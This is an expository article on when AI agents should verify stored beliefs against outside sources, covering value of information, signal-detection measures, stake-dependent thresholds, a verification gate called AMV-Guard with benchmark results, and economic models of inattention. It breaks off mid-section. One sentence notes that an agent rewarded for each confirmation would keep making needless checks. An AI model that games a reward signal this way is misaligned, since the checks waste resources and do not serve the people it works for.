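# When AI agents should check an outside source: trigger rules and how they can be gamed

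## The decision to check, and what can set it off

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with access to tools, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders and changing files. It already holds much of the information it acts on, either in the model itself or in notes from earlier sessions, and some of that information is wrong or out of date. Before acting, it can often consult an external source, meaning anything outside its own memory and reasoning that takes time, money or effort to use, such as a search engine, a database, a sensor or a person. A trigger rule determines when the agent consults a source instead of acting on what it has.

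Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that an agent cannot tell from a memory alone whether it should check that memory before acting. Their example is an agent that arranges deliveries and has a customer's address stored in memory. The customer supplied the address sixty days ago, nothing has contradicted it since, and the agent recorded a confidence of 0.72 alongside it. Whether the agent should confirm the address before sending a parcel depends on whether the parcel contains routine printed documents or an expensive item, even though the address, its age and the recorded confidence are the same in both cases.

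The agent needs a policy for when to check, and there are only a few kinds. It could never check or always check. It could check on a schedule, such as confirming any address older than thirty days, or at random, such as confirming the address for one parcel in ten. Or it could monitor an internal quantity, called the trigger signal, and check when that quantity rises above a set level, called the threshold.

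Wang and colleagues compared agents that never check with agents that always do. In ToolSandbox, a test environment in which agents operate tools such as messaging and Wi-Fi settings, an agent that never checked took a harmful action in 66.67% of cases. An agent that checked everything it could still took one in 23.67%, and used about two units of checking per case. In AppWorld, a second environment with simulated apps, always checking cut harmful actions from 18.95% to 6.32%, but task success fell from 35.5% to 11%, and the agent went ahead with an approved action in only 37% of cases. A check that returns a wrong result can stop an action that was fine. The researchers planted stale facts on purpose, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often deployed agents err. They do show that, besides being slower, an agent that checks everything can still take harmful actions and can complete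 fewer tasks.

A schedule works to the extent that age predicts error. Under the thirty-day rule, the agent would confirm the sixty-day-old address for both the documents and the expensive item, but it would accept without checking an address that a customer gave three weeks ago and moved out of last Tuesday. Random checks aren't directed at bad addresses, so they catch them only in proportion to how many checks the agent makes. But they are unpredictable, which matters once somebody is trying to exploit the agent. A threshold on a signal is meant to trigger checks where the agent needs them, which requires some account of when a check is needed.

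### What a check is worth

The standard measure is the value of information: the expected gain from deciding after a check instead of before it, leaving aside the cost of the check. The usual reference is Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Write o for a possible result of the check, a for an act and U for utility. Then

value of information = Σ P(o) · max E[U(a) | o] − max E[U(a)]

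where the sum runs over the results and each "max" picks the best act. The first term describes an agent that sees the result and then chooses; the second describes an agent that chooses now.

If the same act, a\*, is best whatever the check returns, the first term becomes Σ P(o) · E[U(a\*) | o]. This equals E[U(a\*)], because averaging the conditional expectations over all the results gives the unconditional one. The second term is also E[U(a\*)], so the difference is zero, however much the agent has learned.

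This example uses invented numbers for the parcel and assumes the 0.72 is a true probability, so the address is wrong with probability 0.28. The agent can ship the parcel, or it can abstain and hold it, which costs $20 in delay. The check always correctly shows whether the stored address is right.

If the parcel contains a laptop and a misdelivery costs $1,000, shipping without checking has an expected loss of $280, so an agent that cannot check should hold the parcel and lose $20. An agent that checks will ship when the address is right and hold when it is wrong, for an expected loss of 0.28 × $20, or $5.60. The check is therefore worth $14.40. If the parcel contains leaflets and a misdelivery costs $5, shipping without checking has an expected loss of $1.40. An agent that checks and finds that the address is wrong should still ship, because losing $5 is better than losing $20. Its expected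 loss is still $1.40, so the check is worth nothing even though it removes all doubt about the address.

Under fairly mild conditions, the value of information can be zero but never negative. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the short proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s but left it unpublished. The proof rests on the fact that an agent that can choose a different act for each result does at least as well on average as one that must choose a single act in advance. It does strictly better unless one act is best for every result.

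According to Skyrms, the proof assumes that the check is free and leaves the world as it was. He illustrates a failure of the second condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to revise its beliefs correctly and then act on the revision. If an agent looks something up and then carries on as before, the check has no value, even if the formula predicted some. Language models do not reliably meet this condition. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark of outdated memories on which the best model reached 55.2% accuracy even when it had retrieved the updated evidence.

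A score for checking can show a gain only if it lets the agent choose a different action after bad news. Wang and colleagues show that the score can never be positive if it measures only how far a check lowers the risk of the action the agent is about to take. Good news lowers the estimated risk of that action and bad news raises it. Under Bayes' rule the two cancel exactly on average, which leaves only the penalty for checking, so an agent that followed this score would never check.

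### Agents that cannot do the sum

Applying all this requires a probability for every result and a utility for every act under every result. The economist Herbert Simon held that people and firms mostly have neither. Bounded rationality, a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces to his work of 1957, covers accounts of sensible choice by agents with limited information and limited computing power. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon had already observed that when gathering information costs something, how much to gather becomes part of the decision, and that the agent does not in general know those costs. His substitute was the aspiration level. A person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. If good offers come easily, the level rises, and if they do not, it falls. Simon called this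 satisficing in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He granted that an optimal search can be defined as one that continues until the marginal cost equals the marginal return, but the searcher would have to estimate both quantities in a situation already too complicated to optimise. A fixed threshold seems similar to the house seller's price, since the agent stops looking when its belief seems good enough.

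Thinking has a price too. The statistician L. J. Savage raised this in 1967 as a difficulty for his own theory, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. A person betting on a remote digit of π would, to comply with the theory, have to compute the digit, even where computing it costs more than the prize. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built the price in. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the eventual decision minus the cost, which is usually time, so that an agent should stop deliberating when no remaining computation has positive value. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a summary of a chapter of their book, lists two sorts of computation to skip: the sort whose time cost outweighs the gain, and the sort that cannot make a difference. A query to an outside source fits the same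 scheme. Di Gioia (2026), in *Cognitive Friction*, charges each query for the delay and network load that it adds, and stops the agent when no query is worth its charge. Di Gioia's "value of information", though, is the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as entropy, and that is a different quantity from Howard's. By the entropy measure the leaflet check above scores about 0.86 bits out of a possible 1, and it still cannot change what the agent does. (Rational inattention, the economists' name for leaving information unread because reading it costs more than the expected benefit, rests on the same kind of accounting.)

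### Surprise, disagreement and low confidence

Estimating the value of a check itself takes computation, so an agent has to use a substitute that takes less. Three trigger signals are the natural candidates.

Surprise is how improbable an observation was under the agent's own prediction. It is commonly measured in bits, and an observation to which the agent gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. Say the customer places a new order, and the agent gives probability 0.98 to the billing postcode matching the stored address. A match carries 0.03 bits and a mismatch, at probability 0.02, carries 5.6 bits, so with a threshold of 4 bits only the mismatch triggers a check. A usable rule has to apply surprise to observations that bear on the belief in question, because irrelevant observations can also be improbable. A random eight-digit order number, for example, carries more than 26 bits but is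 no reason to check.

Disagreement is how far apart the predictions of several internal models are. Suppose three models estimate the probability that the address is right. If they give 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20, the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.70. If they give 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, the gap is 0.04. Other measures of spread, such as the variance, also work. This signal needs no new observation, but the agent has to run more than one model.

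Low confidence is the simplest signal. The agent assigns a probability to its own belief, and the signal is 1 minus that probability. The stored address has a confidence of 0.72, which gives a signal of 0.28, so the agent would check it if the threshold were 0.20 but not if it were 0.30.

These quantities can diverge, although they often move together and are easy to treat as one thing called uncertainty. The table uses three models, with their average as the agent's confidence and both thresholds set at 0.30.

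| Models' probabilities that the address is right | Disagreement (highest minus lowest) | Low confidence (1 minus the average) | What sets off a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Both signals |
| 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | Low confidence only |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | Disagreement only |
| 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither |

The bottom row is the difficult case because the agent's numbers are the same whether the customer still lives at the address or moved last week. Skipping the check saves effort if the customer is still there, but leaves the agent confidently wrong if they have moved. Three models that all read the same stale record will agree on the old address. Surprise could still reveal the error, but only if the agent receives an observation that conflicts with the record. If it ships without checking, that may not happen until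 the parcel is returned.

Wang and colleagues describe the confidence that language models report as informative but too high, and as unreliable when the model is confidently wrong. In their tests, the raw figures had an expected calibration error of 0.319, meaning that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. The error fell to 0.082 after they fitted a correction that used other features of each memory, such as its age and source. An address with a recorded confidence of 0.72 may therefore well be right much less than 72% of the time, and a threshold based on the raw number would be subject to the same error.

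### Missed checks and needless checks

A trigger rule can make two kinds of error. In a missed check, the agent should have checked but did not. In a needless check, the agent checked even though checking could not improve its decision enough to be worthwhile. Signal detection theory gives a way to tell whether a rule makes these errors because its signal is poor or because its threshold is in the wrong place.

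Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe the standard picture. Draw two overlapping bell curves along one axis, which here is the trigger signal. One curve shows how the signal varies over cases that need no check. The other, further to the right, shows how it varies over cases that do. The threshold is a vertical line, and the agent checks everything to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of cases needing a check in which the agent checks. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases needing no check in which it checks anyway. Two formulas follow:

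d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ · [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The first measure, d', is sensitivity, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero when the signal carries no information. The second measure, c, is bias, which is how far the threshold lies from the point where the curves cross. An agent that checks readily has a negative c, and one that checks reluctantly has a positive c. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

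One rule catches 84% of errors and makes needless checks in 50% of the cases that need none, so its d' is 1 − 0 = 1. Another catches only 50% of errors but makes needless checks in 16% of those cases, so its d' is 0 − (−1) = 1. They could be the same rule with the threshold in two positions. The table shows the results for 1,000 parcels, 50 of which have a wrong address, supposing that every wrong address is worth a check and no right one is. It also includes a third rule with a better signal.

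| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Wrong addresses caught (of 50) | Needless checks (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 42 | 475 |
| High threshold | 50% | 16% | 1 | +0.5 | 25 | 152 |
| Better signal | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 42 | 152 |

Raising the threshold avoids 323 needless checks but lets 17 more parcels go astray. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what is in the parcels. No threshold can produce the results in the bottom row. As Stanislaw and Todorov point out, the only way to raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together is to reduce the overlap between the curves, which requires a better signal.

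The other policies fit the same scheme. An agent that checks one parcel in ten at random has a hit rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its d' is zero, and checking more often does not change that. Always checking puts both rates at 100%, and never checking puts both at zero. A schedule triggers checks by age, so its sensitivity depends on how well age separates the cases that need a check from those that don't.

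The two measures are easy to confuse when comparing systems. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people in a memory test. One gets 84% of both old and new items right. The other gets 98% of the old items right but only 50% of the new ones, for an average of 74%. Both have a d' of about 2, and the second person's average is lower because they say "old" more readily. Someone comparing two agents by their share of correct decisions could likewise mistake a difference in bias for a difference in the ability to tell cases apart. The two problems also need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in bias, so remedies aimed at bias work, but they would fail if the inspectors' eyes were tiring.

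The formulas assume that both curves are normal and have the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. When the spreads differ, d' changes as the threshold moves, even though the signal has become no better or worse. Trigger signals are likely to break the formulas' assumptions because a confidently wrong agent produces a signal as low as that of an agent that is right, so the curve for errors can have a second hump overlapping the curve for correct beliefs. Suppose that ten of the fifty wrong addresses have signals just like those of right ones. To catch five of the ten, the agent would need a threshold low enough to also send half of the 950 right addresses for a check.

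## Setting the threshold by cost and stakes

The threshold for checking should depend on how much loss an error would cause, which varies by action. Wang and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which an agent is about to take an action that rests on a premise, such as a stored address being right. The agent can proceed, abstain, or accept a penalty to run one check and then decide. Their Proposition 1 shows that if the loss from an error grows while the agent's belief, the check and the penalty for abstaining stay constant, the best first move changes from proceeding to checking, and then to abstaining without a check.

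### Proceed, check or abstain

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the premise being false. Abstaining carries a loss of 10, checking a loss of 1, and acting on a false premise a loss of L. The check returns the right answer 90% of the time, whether the premise is true or false.

An agent that cannot check loses 0.1L on average by proceeding and 10 by abstaining. These losses are equal at L = 100, so the agent should proceed when L is below 100 and abstain when it is above 100.

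To value the check, the agent has to work out how each result would change its belief. The check confirms the premise when the premise is true and the check is right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81), or when the premise is false and the check is wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so 82% of results are confirmations. After a confirmation, the probability that the premise is false is 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. The other 18% of results are refutations. Half of them are correct (0.1 × 0.9) and half are mistaken (0.9 × 0.1), so after a refutation the probability that the premise is false is 50%.

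An agent that checks, proceeds after a confirmation and abstains after a refutation has an expected cost of

1 + 0.18 × 10 + 0.01L = 2.8 + 0.01L

The first term is the loss from running the check, the second is the loss from abstaining after refutations, and the third is the loss from false premises that the check wrongly confirms. Proceeding at once has a lower expected loss than checking when 0.1L is less than 2.8 + 0.01L, which holds for L below about 31. Abstaining at once has a lower expected loss than checking when 2.8 + 0.01L exceeds 10, which holds for L above 720. So the agent should check when L is between about 31 and 720, proceed when it is lower, and abstain when it is higher.

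When L is small, the check isn't worth running because its result hardly matters. If L is below 20, the agent should proceed even after a refutation, since a 50% chance of losing less than 20 is better than a certain loss of 10. If L is between 20 and 31, a refutation would change the agent's decision, but the change would save less than the cost of the check.

At the high end, checking is limited by the 1.2% chance of error that remains after a confirmation. Once L passes 820, the expected loss from that error exceeds 10, so the agent should abstain whatever the check returns, and checking is a waste. Between 720 and 820, a confirmation would still change the decision, but the expected saving is smaller than the cost of the check. A perfect check would leave no chance of error, so the expected cost of checking would be 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 at any stakes, and the agent should check whenever L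 is above 20, with no upper limit. If the check is right only 70% of the time, the agent should use it only when L is between 63 and 187.

The 90% check can save at most 7.2, at L = 100. If it costs more than that, the range disappears and the agent should never use it.

In this model, an agent should check more as the stakes rise, but only up to the point where a check of limited quality can no longer justify going ahead. The limit of 720 applies to this single check. If the agent could run a second, independent check of the same quality and both confirmed the premise, the probability of error would fall to 1 in 730, and proceeding would beat abstaining for losses up to 7,300.

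### Why no fixed level of uncertainty works

The same calculation works with constant stakes and a varying belief. The table still uses the 90% check, its price of 1 and the abstention cost of 10.

| Loss from an error | Proceed if the probability of error is below | Check if it is between | Abstain if it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 20% and 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 2.4% and 44% | 44% |
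| 1,000 | 0.22% | 0.22% and 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.022% | 0.022% and 0.79% | 0.79% |

Suppose an agent checks whenever the probability that a belief is wrong exceeds 5%. With 20 at stake, its checks are needless when that probability is between 5% and 20%. With 1,000 at stake, it misses checks it should make between 0.22% and 5%, and above 7.4% it checks when it should simply abstain. Moving the threshold in either direction reduces one of these errors but increases another. The agent therefore cannot decide whether to check from the memory alone, because the right threshold also depends on the stakes.

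Doctors have worked with a similar pair of limits for decades. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method that Pauker and Kassirer introduced. If the probability of disease is below a "test threshold", the doctor neither tests nor treats, and if it is above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two. One study in the review inferred these limits from doctors' choices in hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For inpatients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the range for the same test was 8.2% to 97% if the patient was stable and 0.08% to 23% if the patient was unstable.

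The review also shows how much the threshold depends on the losses entered into the formula. Expected-utility calculations suggest that a doctor should start treatment for one form of tuberculosis when its probability reaches around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. de Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give a death from unjustified treatment more weight than it has in the calculations. Either the doctors are making a mistake or the calculations leave out something they care about, and there is no way to tell which from the formula. Anyone who sets L for an agent faces the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly specified loss silently moves the boundary between proceeding and declining.

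### The price of the check

The threshold also has to depend on how much the agent loses by checking. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) illustrates this with a puzzle in which one of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can commit to a box immediately or look inside one first, which multiplies its eventual reward by a discount γ. With two boxes, one look reveals where the prize is. The agent's expected reward is p if it commits immediately, where p is its probability for the likelier box, and its reward is certain to be γ if it looks first. It should commit without looking only if p is greater than γ. If looking reduces the reward by 10%, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure before it commits, and if looking reduces the reward by 40%, it needs to be more than 60% sure.

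Checks also differ in cost, and a cut-off on a single score can then fail even if the score is accurate. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Scores Are Not Decisions* for an agent that chooses which tools to acquire for a task. Suppose a database adds 0.6 to the expected value of the result and costs 6 units, a search adds 0.3 and costs 1 unit, and each unit of cost is worth 0.2. The agent should acquire the search, which adds 0.3 at a cost of 0.2, and skip the database, which adds 0.6 at a cost of 1.2. But any rule that accepts all tools above some score must take the database whenever it takes the search, because the database has the higher score. The proof assumes that the value of a set of tools is the sum of their individual values. Feng and colleagues also find that when all the tools cost the same and the scores rank them by value, the best rule reduces to a threshold,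 which helps explain why tuned thresholds often do well in practice.

Some designs consider the stakes but still compare a single total with a fixed threshold. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) introduces EnvProbe, which scores each of an agent's beliefs on four things: its importance to the task, its bearing on the next action, the time since the agent last verified it, and the agent's reported uncertainty. EnvProbe adds up the four scores and checks the highest-scoring belief if its total passes the threshold. Adding the scores is questionable because a high score on one count can make up for a zero on another. The expected loss from an error is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause, so an important belief may need no check if it is almost certainly right, and a doubtful belief needs none if nothing depends on it. *CASEL* (2026), another method for agents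 that use tools, multiplies the estimated probability of failure by its consequence, then chooses among acting, verifying, trying the action in a sandbox, asking for clarification, seeking approval and abstaining.

Each check in EnvProbe uses up a step that the agent could have spent on its task, so an agent can end up with more accurate beliefs but complete fewer tasks. In one of Song and Cai's test environments, removing reported uncertainty from the sum raised the final accuracy of the agent's beliefs from 43.1% to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%.

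### A gate that values each check

Evidence so far suggests that telling a language model the stakes and leaving the decision to it works poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that as the penalty for errors rises, models' stated confidence stays stable, yet the models fail to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) lists several other studies in which stated penalties had only a weak effect on decisions. Wang and colleagues instead put the calculation in a separate program, AMV-Guard, which sits between the part of the agent that plans an action and the part that carries it out.

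The gate's score for a check accounts for the possibility that the result will change the agent's decision. Without that possibility, the score could never be positive. In the example above with L = 100, proceeding without a check has an expected loss of 10. The expected loss of proceeding falls to about 1.2 after a confirmation and rises to 50 after a refutation. These results have probabilities of 82% and 18%, so if the agent proceeds either way, the average loss is still exactly 10. If the agent can abstain after a refutation, the loss in that case is 10 instead of 50. The average then falls to 2.8, so the check is worth 7.2 before its price is subtracted.

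For each action that would change something in the world, the gate works as follows:

1. It lists the premises on which the action depends. A language model proposes some and a set of rules about the tools proposes others.
2. It estimates the probability that each premise is wrong, using the corrected confidence figures instead of the raw ones.
3. If a required premise is almost certainly false (a probability of at least 95% in the main tests), the gate rejects the action and returns the evidence to the agent, which can propose a different one.
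4. If a premise has no usable check, or two sources contradict each other and nothing resolves the conflict, the gate abstains.
5. Otherwise it computes, for every check that it can still afford, how much the expected cost of the final decision would fall, minus the price. It runs the best check if the result is positive, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts again from step 3.
6. If no single check is worth its price, the gate looks for a pair that is, and runs the first of the two.
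7. When nothing is left worth checking, it proceeds if the expected loss and the probability of harm are both under set limits and proceeding costs no more than abstaining. If not, it abstains.

Step 6 matters because two checks can be worth making together even when neither is worth making alone. Suppose an action depends on two premises, each with a 20% chance of being false. Acting when either is false means a loss of 100, abstaining a loss of 10, and each perfect check a loss of 1. Confirming one premise still leaves an expected loss of 20 from acting, so the agent would abstain anyway. But both premises are true 64% of the time. If the agent checks the second premise only when the first holds, and acts only when both hold, its expected loss falls from 10 to 5.4. On Wang and colleagues' development data, looking ahead to pairs of checks raised the share of safe actions that the gate let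 through from 17% to 100%, and the gate let through no harmful actions in either case.

### How the gate performed

Wang and colleagues ran the gate three times on 640 test cases in ToolSandbox and counted harmful executions in the 600 cases where the agent had not misunderstood the task in its first proposal. They compared the gate with several alternatives, including their adaptations of EnvProbe and of the cost-aware method from *Calibrate-Then-Act*. The "static" version has the same information as the gate but chooses its checks in advance and does not revise that choice as results come in.

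| Method | Harmful executions | Average checking cost | Cases in which the agent acted | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% | 68.23% |
| Verify everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% | 74.58% |
| EnvProbe, after Song and Cai | 49.00% | 2.018 | 87.00% | 74.48% |
| Cost-aware rule, after Ding and colleagues | 63.61% | 0.123 | 96.89% | 67.71% |
| AMV-Guard, static | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% | 72.34% |
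| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% | 73.91% |

An agent could reach zero harm by declining everything, so the column showing how often it acted matters too. With the gate, the agent acted in 44.17% of cases. The gate let through every safe original action, which accounted for a third of all cases, and the rest of the 44.17% came from new proposals the agent made after the gate rejected its first. The gate spent 33.9% less on checks than the static version.

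The agent that verified everything still let harm through because, when it ran out of checks, it didn't test whether the remaining risk was acceptable. It called the cheapest available source first and kept going until no usable one remained or the budget was gone. Then it abstained if some premise had no source to cover it, and otherwise proceeded. Some of the sources were right only 70% or 90% of the time. With 1,000 at stake, the agent would have acted on a single confirmation from a 90% source, which the earlier arithmetic showed is not enough to justify acting.

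A separate experiment changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels. The gate checked in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. A rule based on uncertainty alone checked in every case, yet it still took harmful actions in 28.2% of high-loss cases, while the gate took none. In medium-loss cases, however, the gate took harmful actions 64.2% of the time, the same rate as a version that ignored the size of the loss. Presumably the gate's model treated those losses as tolerable while the scoring counted them as harm. If so, the gate's protection depended on how accurate its loss figures were.

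The zero in the table also depends on good probabilities. When Wang and colleagues gave the gate the raw confidence figures instead of the corrected ones, it ran no checks and 65.83% of cases ended in harm, almost the same as always proceeding. The result depends on finding the right premises too. Harmful executions rose to 8.23% with types of tools the system had not seen before and to 15.19% with unfamiliar domains, because the gate can't check an unlisted premise. The gate also does not catch bad plans. Harm was 7.03% across all actions in the main test, including those where the agent had misunderstood the task from the start.

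The gate's advantage was smaller in AppWorld, where Wang and colleagues carried over only the core calculation, with one combined premise and one combined check for each action.

| Method | Harmful executions | Average checking cost | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 18.95% | 0 | 35.5% |
| Verify everything | 6.32% | 5.600 | 11.0% |
| AMV-Guard, static | 8.42% | 2.655 | 30.5% |
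| AMV-Guard | 7.89% | 2.090 | 28.0% |

In this second environment, the gate again did less checking than the static version, this time by 21.3%, but it completed slightly fewer tasks and allowed slightly fewer of the safe actions (70.53% against 72.63%). Unlike in the first environment, it also let some harmful actions through. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for the gate's rate of harmful executions is about 4% to 12%, and the static version's is nearly the same.

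### When checking pays in two separate ranges

In all the cases so far, the beliefs worth checking form one unbroken range, so a rule with a cut-off at each end, both moving with the stakes, would be enough. *Two Motives for Verification in Information Cascades* (Cheredina and Lukyanov, 2026) describes a case where such a rule is not enough. Its model concerns people who act one after another and can see what others did before them, but the result about checking applies to a single decision.

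An agent has to bet on whether a claim is true and earns 1 point for being right. Before betting, it can give up points to run a test that can prove the claim. The test succeeds with probability p if the claim is true and always fails if it is false. A success also earns a bonus, such as a prize or credit for a discovery. In the paper's example, p is ½, the bonus is 2 points and running the test takes 0.7 points.

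How much the test improves the agent's bet depends on x, its belief that the claim is true. Below ½, the agent would bet against the claim, and a successful test saves it from a mistake, for an expected gain of x/2. Between ½ and ⅔, it would bet on the claim, and a failed test makes it switch, for an expected gain of 1 − 1.5x. Above ⅔, it bets on the claim even after a failed test, so the test doesn't improve the bet. The expected bonus is 2 × x/2 = x, which keeps growing as the agent becomes more confident in the claim.

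| Belief that the claim is true | Gain from a better bet | Expected bonus | Total minus the cost of 0.7 | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.10 | No |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | +0.05 | Yes |
| 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.65 | −0.025 | No |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.10 | Yes |

The agent should test when its belief is between 7/15 (about 0.47) and 0.6, or above 0.7. Between 0.6 and 0.7, the test is nearly useless for the bet, and the bonus is not yet likely enough to justify the test on its own.

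Cheredina and Lukyanov prove that there are never more than two such ranges, and they give the conditions for having two. These conditions are fairly narrow in the example. With the same test and bonus, the gap appears only if the cost is at least ⅔ and less than ¾. The gap remains if the test occasionally gives a false positive. Both ranges depend on the bonus. Even at a belief of 0.5, where the test improves the bet most, the improvement is worth only 0.25, less than the cost of 0.7, so an agent with no bonus to gain would never run this test.

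None of the checks in the upper range can change what the agent does. A designer would probably call them all needless, yet they are the best choice for an agent with these rewards. An AI agent that earned extra reward in training for every confirmation it produced would have the same incentive to keep checking things it was already sure of.

People don't test claims they think are unlikely to be true. In the full model, each person's actions and test results shape what the next person believes. Because every test has a cost, testing eventually stops with probability one. The shared belief can fall so low that nobody tests the claim again and everyone bets against it, even if it is true.

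## Trigger rules in theories of bounded rationality

Wang and colleagues' gate needs a probability for every premise and a loss for every mistake before it can decide whether to check. Economists and decision theorists have modelled agents that look only some of the time, often with much simpler rules. The models differ in what the agent watches and how it reacts, and two do not involve consulting a source.

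| Model | What the agent watches | When it reacts | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Time since the last look | At a fixed interval | Observes everything and makes a new plan |
| Review dated by the state | The error it found at the last look | Sooner if that error was almost worth correcting | Observes, then corrects only large errors |
| Rational inattention | Its own uncertainty | When uncertainty exceeds a level set by stakes and price | Moves part of the way towards the new evidence |
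| Sparse attention | How much each variable usually matters | When the usual effect exceeds a cut-off | Takes that variable into account, often only in part |
| Hypothesis testing | The probability it gave to what just happened | When that probability is very low | Reconsiders its model of the world |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The rewards that rival hypotheses promise | When a promise exceeds its own estimate | Tries the hypothesis out and keeps a record |

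### Checks on a schedule

Ricardo Reis's *Inattentive Producers* (2006) models firms that pay a fixed cost each time they find out what price they should charge. A firm learns everything when it looks and nothing in between, so it plans its prices at each look and follows that plan until the next.

A small example shows how such an agent picks its interval. Suppose its estimate of some quantity is exact just after a check, and the variance of its error then grows by 0.02 per period. Its loss in each period is the square of the error, and a check costs K = 1. If it checks every T periods, the variance averages 0.01T between checks and the checks cost 1/T per period, so

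average cost per period = 1/T + 0.01T

This is lowest at T = √(2K / variance growth) = √(2/0.02) = 10 periods, where checks and errors each contribute 0.1 per period, for a total of 0.2. Checking every five or every twenty periods raises the total to 0.25, so getting the interval wrong by a factor of two adds only a quarter. Because of the square root, quadrupling K doubles the best interval between checks.

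Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2016), in *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers*, derive the same square-root rule for a firm whose looks cost little. The interval between looks grows as looks become more expensive, and once a single look costs as much as all the profit the firm would earn without ever looking, the firm stops looking permanently. The interval should be constant even if the cost of a look varies at random, provided the firm cannot predict the variation. It changes only if the firm learns something at one look about what the next will cost, or about how fast its information will go out of date. In one version of the model, a firm that knows its next look will be cheap delays it until its information is older and the look is worth more.

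If the quantity jumps just after a check, the agent in the example acts on the old figure for the next ten periods, and anyone who knows the schedule can predict this.

### Letting the state set the date

An agent can check a source whenever its error gets large only if it knows the error without checking. In a standard economic model, a firm always knows the gap between its price and the best price, and pays only to change the price (the "menu cost"). It therefore waits until the gap passes a threshold and then closes it. If the firm had to pay to see the gap, it could not use the gap to decide when to pay.

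Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2010), in *Optimal Price Setting with Observation and Menu Costs*, study a firm that pays both for looking and for changing its price. The size of the gap can then affect the date of a review only through what the firm saw at the last one. When there is no inflation, their approximate solution for a firm that looks and leaves its price alone is

time to the next look = longest interval − gap² / variance growth

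Suppose the longest interval is 10 periods, the variance again grows by 0.02 per period, and the firm doesn't correct gaps smaller than 0.3. If it finds a gap of 0.1, it checks again after 9.5 periods. If it finds 0.2, it checks after 8, and if it finds 0.29, after about 5.8, because a gap that size could soon be worth correcting. If it finds 0.4, it corrects the price, which resets the gap to zero, and waits the full 10 periods. So the firm waits longer after finding a large gap than after finding a moderate one.

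An AI agent is in the same position as this firm. It can't use an error in the customer's address as the trigger for a check, because only the check would reveal the error. It has to use a signal it can observe without checking, such as surprise, disagreement or its own confidence, and that signal may not correlate with the error.

Surveys of firms suggest that many checks change nothing. In figures that Alvarez and colleagues collected, the median euro-area firm reviewed its price 2.7 times a year and changed it once. In the UK, the medians were four reviews and two changes. The answers are rough, since 19% of the German firms reported changing their price more often than they reviewed it. Alvarez and colleagues think firms really make between one and two reviews per change. In their model, a firm can't know beforehand which reviews will matter, so the unproductive ones are not mistakes.

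An outside observer also can't easily tell why an agent seldom looks. In the published version of the paper, Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello (2011) point out that a firm may look infrequently because changing its price is expensive, even if looking is cheap. Information has little value if it reveals an error that the firm would not bother to correct. Similarly, making searches free might not lead an AI agent to check more often if it seldom checks because it can't easily change its plan.

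### Paying for attention by the amount

The firm in Reis's model rarely looks at the world, but sees it exactly when it does. In *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003), Christopher Sims instead let the agent choose how much information to take in. Information is always available, but absorbing it uses up a limited capacity, which Sims measured by the fall in entropy, so the agent perceives the world continuously but imprecisely.

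Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2026), in *Overprecision and (Ir)rational Inattention*, set out a version simple enough to solve by hand. The agent has a belief with some variance and loses φ for each unit of variance that remains when it acts. Attention has a price λ, and reducing the variance costs

(λ/2) · ln(variance before / variance after)

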